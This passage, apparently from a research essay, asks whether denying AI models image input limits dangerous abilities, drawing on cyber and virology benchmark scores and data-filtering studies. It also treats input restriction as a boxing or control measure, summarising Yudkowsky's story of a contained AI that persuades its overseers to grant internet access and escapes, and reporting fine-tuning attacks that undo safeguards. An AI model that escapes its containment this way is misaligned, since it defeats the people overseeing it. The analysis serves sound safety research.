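| ExploitBench (attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

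More recently, in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI produced this figure itself, and its test set-up may differ from CAISI's.

### Why the gap is not the price of missing vision

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 come from different companies and differ in nearly everything else too, so the gap of about half a year between them can't be attributed to a lack of images. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and SemiAnalysis reports that it was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish such figures for their models, so outsiders can't correct for size, data or computation.

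CAISI's scores also fit poorly with an explanation based on vision. GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 38 points on PortBench, and a lack of image input seems unlikely to explain that gap, because the benchmark involves only rewriting command-line programs. In mathematics GLM-5.2 trails by less than a point, though part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, since it scores 98.6% there.

The two text-only models also performed differently from each other. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did worse than an older, weaker model. Something other than input modality caused that difference, and it could cause a similar difference between GLM-5.2 and a closed model.

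Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that accepts images. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI jointly found that K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained well behind the leading US models. So an open model with vision also has a large gap. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, may be part of the reason for the gap. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 doesn't show that vision helped it, since K3 is also newer and comes from a different company.

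The gap between open and closed models isn't limited to cyber. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months.

One way missing vision could lower a cyber score is if a task includes something visual, such as a program with a graphical interface and no usable text version. This doesn't affect scores on tasks made of code and command-line output, so Baseten's adapter for GLM-5.2, for example, would make no difference there.

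The other possibility is that training on images would have made the language model itself better at hacking. *More Than Seeing* found that images made little difference to general language scores, but its models were far too small to attack a network, so the effect on a model the size of GLM-5.2 is unknown. Measuring it would require two large models that differ only in whether they were trained on images, and no developer has an obvious commercial reason to pay for them.

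### What the cyber scores do establish

A model that accepts only text roughly matched the best closed models of February 2026, so a system can reach that level without image input.

In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular places the model in the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of the tasks in two sets of long tasks, often finishing the early stages of an attack and then failing to build on them to complete the rest. AISI saw something similar on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such stalls come from too little cyber skill or from difficulty sustaining a long plan, but neither explanation involves vision.

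These scores probably understate what the models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them, and CAISI left the models' own safety training in place. A determined user can get more out of a model with open weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking and at biological threats. Even then it did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below the "High" level of its risk framework in both areas. That result reassured OpenAI about gpt-oss in 2025, but it is weak evidence about GLM-5.2, which is much newer.

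Governments are already concerned about current capabilities. AISI concludes that defenders have little time to prepare before today's leading cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-development tasks, although it refused most openly malicious requests.

### Virology questions with and without pictures

Biology is a harder test for text-only models because researchers judge many laboratory experiments by eye and show pictures to a colleague when something goes wrong.

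The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure this kind of help. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the 2025 version, which has 322 questions about practical problems. Of these, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. Virologists wrote the questions, others reviewed them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search.

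In the multiple-choice version, each question has between four and ten statements, and a model has to select every correct one and no others. Picking at random succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements (16 possible selections) and about 0.1% with ten (1,024). Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

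Scores on the whole test have risen since then. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. The later GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without OpenAI's Codex software, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

A single score for a mixed test doesn't tell us how well a model handles the pictures. If $T$ is the percentage correct on the text questions and $I$ the percentage correct on those with images, the overall score is

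$$F = \frac{101\,T + 221\,I}{322}.$$

For GPT-5.5, $F$ is 52.0. If it got 60% of the text questions right, it must have got about 48% of the image questions right. If it got only 50% of the text questions right, that figure rises to about 53%. Even if it got every text question right, it must still have got about 30% of the image questions right, so its score can't have come from the text questions alone.

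That still doesn't show that it used the images. A blind baseline on the 221 questions would help to settle this.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides a good independent set of scores for the text part of the test. The developer, Reflection, ran 13 open-weight models on the 107 text questions in a revised version and left out the 172 questions with images.

| System | Accepts images | Text part of the revised VCT |
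|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | no | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | no | 52.0 |
| Kimi K3 | yes | 50.5 |
| Human experts | | 21.1 |

GLM-5.2 scored highest of the 13. Its lead over Kimi K3 could easily be chance with only 107 questions, but both text-only models scored far above the experts. The text questions don't seem to be easier, at least for people, since experts did about as well on them (21.1%) as on the whole earlier version (22.1%).

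GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on only text questions from the revised virology test, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full original test, including its pictures. These scores therefore don't show that GLM-5.2, the text-only model, is better at virology.

Several of SecureBio's other tests contain no images. One of them, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers the pathogens that biosecurity experts worry about most. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7% on it and Kimi K3 60%, while half of the experts tested scored below 31% on questions matched to their own fields. On World-Class Biology, a set of free-form questions that very few people can answer, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 38.2%, Kimi K3 47.9% and the average biologist with a PhD less than 14%. Images can't have contributed directly to K3's lead on this test, since the questions had none.

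### From answers to real help

A high score on written questions is weak evidence that a model would help someone do harm. Reflection ran a trial in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical misuse task, using only their assigned model. Ten used Kimi K3 and ten used an early version of Reflection's Beam. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, which accounts for most of the difference between the groups. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

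The trial is too small to settle much, and nobody tried to carry out the plans. But eight of the ten people using K3 made no progress, even though it accepts images and scores more than twice as high as experts on written virology questions. For those eight, the obstacle was something other than the model's inputs.

Pictures might matter more later, when a person is in a laboratory and an experiment has failed. A trained virologist can describe what went wrong well enough for a text-only model to help, but a novice may leave out an important detail without realizing that it matters. A model that accepts images could detect that detail in a photograph. This is the most plausible way for vision to add to biological risk, and it would add most for the least skilled users.

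There is a little evidence that current models can interpret images like this. SecureBio's experts showed GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, and it interpreted both correctly and identified why they mattered. This is only an anecdote, and publication-style charts are much tidier than a novice's photograph. Researchers could measure the benefit of image input by giving two groups of novices the same problem and the same model, with one group sending photographs and the other only written descriptions.

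### Locating a photograph and moving a robot

Hacking and written biology tasks suit a text-only model because the material is already text. Other dangerous abilities depend on facts found only in a particular scene.

One dangerous capability is working out where somebody took a photograph, which could help a stalker find a person who has posted a picture from home. Clues include road markings, plants, power sockets and the language on signs. A text-only model may have read about all of these. If the user says that the kitchen has a certain kind of socket and that a street sign visible through the window is in Portuguese, the model can narrow down the country. But it can't start until somebody describes the clues, and the user may not realise that the socket is one.

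Without the image or any other clues, a model can only guess, as GPT-6 Astra had to on visual tasks without their pictures.

Many cameras, however, store a photograph's coordinates in the file, so a text-only model with a tool that reads them can get the location without clues such as socket styles. A fair test of visual geolocation would therefore remove the stored data, then compare how far the model's guesses are from the true place when it receives the photograph, a description or neither.

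Controlling some robots also depends on perception, but a model can program a laboratory machine that moves liquids around without seeing anything. The machine has a known layout, so the program can state every position in advance. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to write such a program, which it can check in a simulator. The pre-release GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert.

A kitchen robot that has to move a tea towel away from a burner cannot rely on fixed coordinates, because the towel hangs differently each time. A separate vision program could send the towel's position to a text-only model as numbers, but those numbers may arrive too slowly. If the towel is swinging at 30 centimetres per second and the model gets one report per second, the reported position can be wrong by up to 30 centimetres. This delay would affect slow, deliberate movements much less than catching or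 pouring.

To measure how much a robot depends on its cameras, researchers would have to run it on the same tasks with images, with positions given as text, and with neither. Its success rate with the cameras on isn't enough. Until they run these tests, the case that these two abilities need perception rests mostly on what information the tasks require. That argument is strong unless another program can supply the information.

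The table sets out where this leaves each kind of ability.

| Domain | Does text suffice? | Do images add anything? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes, to about the level of the best closed models of February 2026 | Probably little when the target is code | Strong that text suffices; weak on the effect of image training |
| Long attacks on a network | Partly; GLM-5.2 stalls before the end | Unknown | Moderate; few tests, and the cause of the stalls is unclear |
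| Written biology questions | Yes, well above the experts' scores | Not needed | Strong for answering questions; weak for real-world harm |
| Laboratory problems with pictures | Only if someone can describe the picture | Probably, most of all for novices | Weak; mixed scores don't separate the effect of the images |
| Programming a robot with a fixed layout | Probably | Probably little | Weak; one task in a simulator |
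| Locating a photograph | Only with a description or stored coordinates | Yes | Strong argument, but no direct comparison |
| Robots that handle moving objects | Only if other sensors or programs report positions fast enough | Yes | Good argument, but no direct comparison |

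## Limiting what a system can observe as a safety boundary

If a dangerous ability depends on facts about a particular scene, as working out where a photograph was taken does, a developer might block it by keeping those facts from the system. AI safety researchers use the term capability control for measures that limit what a system can do, whatever its goals. The best-known measure is boxing, which usually means restricting a system's outputs, for example by letting it answer questions but not run programs. Researchers less often propose restricting its inputs.

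Restricting outputs fails if the system can persuade the people who read its answers, and more capable systems will probably be better at that. But even a very intelligent system can't act on a fact if nothing it has received bears on that fact. Suppose a harmful plan requires a certain amount of information about the outside world. If the developer keeps the system's total below that amount, counting both its training and everything it has received since, the hope is that the plan will fail however capable the system becomes.

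### A bound from control theory

The best formal support for this idea comes from Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They measure uncertainty about a system's state X by its entropy,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of state x. Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits, and a state known for certain has an entropy of 0. A controller is anything that acts on the system, and to control the system it must be able to reduce this entropy.

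An open-loop controller acts without observing the current state, while a closed-loop controller observes it first. What the second kind learns is the mutual information between the system and the controller,

$$I(X;C) = H(X) + H(C) - H(X,C),$$

where C is the controller's own state, which determines its action, and $H(X,C)$ is the entropy of the two together. If C is unrelated to X, the mutual information is zero. The theorem is

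$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C).$$

The left side is the reduction in entropy that the controller achieves with observation. The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any of its actions can achieve without observation.

Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof that a controller can reduce uncertainty about the state by at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$. Observation lowers the average uncertainty by exactly $I(X;C)$. The controller then acts on the states that are still possible, as an open-loop controller would, so its action removes at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ more.

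Suppose a kettle stands on a turntable and is equally likely to be at the front, right, back or left. A controller tries to bring it to the front and can turn the table by any number of quarter turns. Without observation, every turn leaves the four positions equally likely, so the first term is zero. Now add a one-bit sensor that reports whether the kettle is in the front-or-right half or the back-or-left half. The controller leaves the table alone in the first case and makes a half turn in the second. The kettle always ends up at the front or on the right, so one bit of uncertainty remains.

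| What the controller observes | Information (bits) | Entropy afterwards (bits) | Chance that the kettle ends at the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Which half, wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 1.47 | 45% |
| Which half | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The exact position | 2 | 0 | 100% |

In every row, the reduction in entropy equals the information observed, which is the most the theorem allows.

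One bit of observation can add more than one bit of control compared with what the controller could do blind from the same starting point. People sometimes summarise the theorem as "one bit of observation gives at most one bit of control", which can be wrong under that comparison. Suppose a kettle is equally likely to be at the right, front, back or left of a table. The controller can turn the table once and then push once, using an arm that moves the kettle from the right to the front but can't reach the back or left. Without observation, this merges two of the four positions and lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. With the one-bit sensor, the controller can first turn the kettle into the arm's half and then push, so the kettle always ends at the front and the entropy falls to 0. The one-bit observation therefore increases the entropy reduction by 1.5 bits.

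The theorem still holds, because its first term covers every possible starting distribution. If the kettle is equally likely to be at the front or on the right, the push alone removes one bit, so the limit is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. A developer who measured only how well a system performs blind in its usual circumstances could underestimate how much a little information would add.

A controller needs to observe a system when every available action increases its uncertainty about that system. Touchette and Lloyd apply their theorem to chaotic systems, in which small differences between states grow rapidly. If each step doubles the range of possible states, the controller must take in at least one bit per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing. Similarly, a robot following a swinging tea towel soon loses track of it if the robot's sensors are switched off.

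### Why the bound does not single out images

The theorem applies to information in any form. The sentence "The kettle is on the left" provides both of the missing bits, while a sharp photograph of the ceiling provides neither. A description, a list of buttons on a screen, the coordinates stored in an image file, or a page in the training text that mentioned where this kettle stands would all count towards the system's total. Withholding images therefore limits a system in the theorem's sense only if nothing else carries the same information.

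General knowledge about kitchens doesn't change the theorem's limit, because the theorem already assumes that the controller chooses its actions as well as possible. Such knowledge can still help a real model. If most people leave the kettle at the back of the turntable, a model that has read this can make a half turn without observing anything and will usually be right. Leaving such facts out of its training may keep the model well below the limit, but that protection depends on how much the model can work out for itself.

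Entropy is also a poor measure of harm. Touchette and Lloyd point out that an action can reduce entropy without any observation if it sends many states to the same result. On the turntable, a fixed bar that sweeps the kettle to the front from any position would remove all 2 bits. Similarly, a program can erase a disk by overwriting every file without reading any of them. Other harmful acts, such as starting a fire, may increase entropy. The success of a burglary can depend on a single bit, such as whether an alarm is switched on.

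*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to convex cost functions, such as the squared distance from a target. This extension allows some errors to count as worse than others, but a developer would still need to know how much information a given harm requires. A developer can count the bits for a kettle with four positions, but has no established way to do so for a cyberattack.

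A small amount of information can also give access to much more. For example, a random 40-bit password might open an archive of millions of documents. Touchette and Lloyd extend their result to control over time by counting the new information that the controller gathers at each stage. The limit therefore grows as the system reads more, so a developer would have to count the information in the documents as well as the password.

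### How much a few frames could reveal

Limiting a system's inputs is safe only if the system can't infer the rest. Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, argues that people greatly underestimate how much a sufficiently intelligent system could infer from very little data. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI.)

Most of the piece is a story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten or dim, about one per second, and people treat each change as one bit of a message. After a month and a half they have received 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. The bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell.

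After ten years of analysis, two theories remain. Either the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by fixed rules. When a second grid starts to arrive, its first 128 bits fit small movements of the objects but not the automaton. People have to make major revisions to their inferred physics after the third grid, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

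The people in the story eventually conclude that they live in a simulation and that the senders are not very bright. They work out the senders' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and build machines in the senders' world. This takes three days in the senders' time. The people represent an AI, and the senders represent the humans who believe they have contained it.

Yudkowsky's most specific claim is that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts the theoretical limit that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. A bit uncorrelated with a quantity also reveals nothing about it. But the first limit is very loose, since twenty bits are enough to pick out one of about a million equally likely possibilities,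 and a hundred bits are enough to pick out one of about 10³⁰.

titotal (2023), in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, replies that this counts bits without asking what they are about. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist.) A 400-megapixel photograph taken in the dark with the lens cap on contains almost no information about the room. The first few frames of the apple would reveal a lot, including three-dimensional objects and perhaps acceleration. After that, each frame mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed.

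The footage also can't be used to distinguish between the theories that matter. According to Newton, two apples attract each other, but a webcam would show them falling side by side without moving closer together. By Newton's formula, apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, that would move each of them about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze exerts billions of times more force on an apple.

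To explain the fall by Newtonian gravity, the system would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Simpler explanations fit equally well, such as the ground exerting a constant force on everything or the camera being in an accelerating spaceship. Evidence for general relativity over Newtonian gravity came from precise astronomy, including a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

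titotal illustrates the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and asks the reader to imagine deriving relativity from them. Both pictures turn out to be computer-generated, by software that included neither Newtonian gravity nor relativity.

One commenter objects that a superintelligence might find relativity as simple as Newton's theory, and so shouldn't need special evidence before considering it. This is a reasonable point about how to rank the two theories, but it doesn't address the earlier problem that the webcam never shows masses attracting each other.

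Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims only that the system would think of relativity, while titotal argues that it would have no good reason to believe it. Yudkowsky's own story supports titotal, because ten years of brilliant analysis could not settle which theory was right and 128 new bits did. A system that needs to act on its conclusions usually has to choose between theories, so withholding observations can limit even a very intelligent system.

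The dispute matters less for current language models, which have already learned about gravity from physics textbooks. For them, the practical question is which withheld facts can be inferred from the inputs they do receive. Suppose a developer withholds a kitchen photograph so that the model can't tell whether a burner is lit. If the user mentions that the tea towel smells scorched, the model can guess that one is. The developer can rely on the restriction only for facts that are nearly unrelated to everything else the model receives, and it is hard to know in advance which facts those are.

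### Leaving a subject out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a related restriction in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They aimed to make an open-weight model safe to release by ensuring that it had never learned the subject.

The researchers built a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to select some flagged documents to keep. Building and running the filters took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

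The researchers measured what the models knew with questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of relatively harmless knowledge used as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they removed questions that three other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model scores each answer separately and can't compare them. Random guessing would score about 25% on both. The table gives the percentage correct, with MMLU as a measure of general knowledge.

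| Training data | Four options shown | Each answer scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weaker filter in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

On the harder version, the filtered models scored at or slightly above chance and lost little general knowledge. They stayed well above 25% when they could compare the options, perhaps because some shortcuts remained. The unfiltered model was also weak, so there was little knowledge to remove.

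The restriction held up well when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over about 10,000 steps. They report that this is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, circuit breaking, but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

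O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run one could probably run it for longer. They expect getting good data to be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The restriction failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they could still use facts they had not learned in training.

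Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of text on the forbidden subject, made it harder for the filtered models to use the abstracts. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with a supplied abstract, every defence they tested failed. They also note that someone who can find the right passage could often read it without the model's help, which limits how much the model adds. The ability of filtered models to use supplied material could also be useful to a provider hosting one, who could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

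Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data works better in larger models, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

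They also describe how material can get past a restriction on training data. The developers of GPT-2 trained it on English documents, but some contained short passages of French, and the model learned basic French from them.

Both studies restricted a subject rather than a type of input. Leaving out virology papers removes information about viruses, but a model trained without photographs still has whatever people have written about every subject. The text-only models scored far above experts on written virology questions, which shows how much this difference matters. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that a training-time restriction can last, but it doesn't show that excluding images would produce the same kind of ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

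### Modality in European law

The European Union's AI Act treats a model's modalities as one sign of what it can do. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as assessing and reducing that risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The criteria include the model's input and output modalities, including specific types of data such as biological sequences. Others are the number of parameters, the training data, test results, the tools the model can use and how many people use it.

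The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use modality for an earlier question, whether a model is general-purpose at all. As a rough criterion, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text. The modality part of this test concerns outputs, so a model that doesn't accept images as input can still meet it. A model that meets the criterion can still fall outside the definition if it does only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech. The Commission argues that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality gives it such a wide range of abilities.

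A text-only model can therefore easily qualify. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, this gives at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is nearly a hundred times the guidelines' figure for a general-purpose model and close to the threshold for systemic risk.

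### Four conditions for a reliable boundary

For a restriction on inputs to prevent a harm reliably, four conditions have to hold:

1. The harm requires the withheld information.
2. The system can't infer the information from what it already has.
3. No person or tool can supply the information later.
4. Someone can enforce the restriction for as long as the danger lasts.

The first condition rules out using an image restriction to prevent most hacking, since text-only models have already roughly matched the best closed models of February 2026 on some cyber tests. The condition can also fail if the system can make many guesses. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a system allowed three guesses succeeds 0.03% of the time, while a system with unlimited guesses always succeeds. Each rejected guess is also an observation, because it rules out one possibility.

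Developers can test the second condition by giving the most capable model available every input they intend to allow, asking it for the withheld fact and comparing its accuracy with chance. If it does better than chance, the allowed inputs reveal information about the fact. Even if it doesn't, a later model may find a clue that this one missed, so developers have to repeat the test as models improve.

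The third condition is difficult to meet for any system that talks to people, because a user can describe a photograph or paste in a paper, and a search tool can find one. The condition is easier to meet when a system needs the information quickly or the information is hard to put into words, as when a robot catches something.

The fourth condition can hold for a hosted model but not for one with open weights, because other people can add an image encoder to it for thousands of dollars. Enforcing the limit on inputs helps even where images add little capability, because every extra input channel gives attackers another way to send a system malicious instructions.

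The table applies the conditions to four cases.

| Restriction | Harm requires the information | Can't be inferred | Can't be supplied later | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No images for a model that searches code for flaws | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | Only if hosted |
| No dangerous biology in an open-weight model's training data | Probably, if users lack it too | Held in small models | No; a passage in the prompt is enough | No, though reversing it takes effort |
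| No photographs for a hosted model that could locate people | Yes | Depends on what else the user says | No; users can describe the clues | Yes, by the provider |
| No cameras or other position sensors for a robot near moving objects | For harm that requires aim, yes | Mostly | Yes, if nothing else reports positions in time | Yes, if the operator controls the hardware |

The robot comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but only for harm that requires aim, since a robot arm moving blindly can still knock a pan off the stove. The restriction also keeps the robot from preventing some accidents. If it can't locate the tea towel, it can't move the towel away from the flame.
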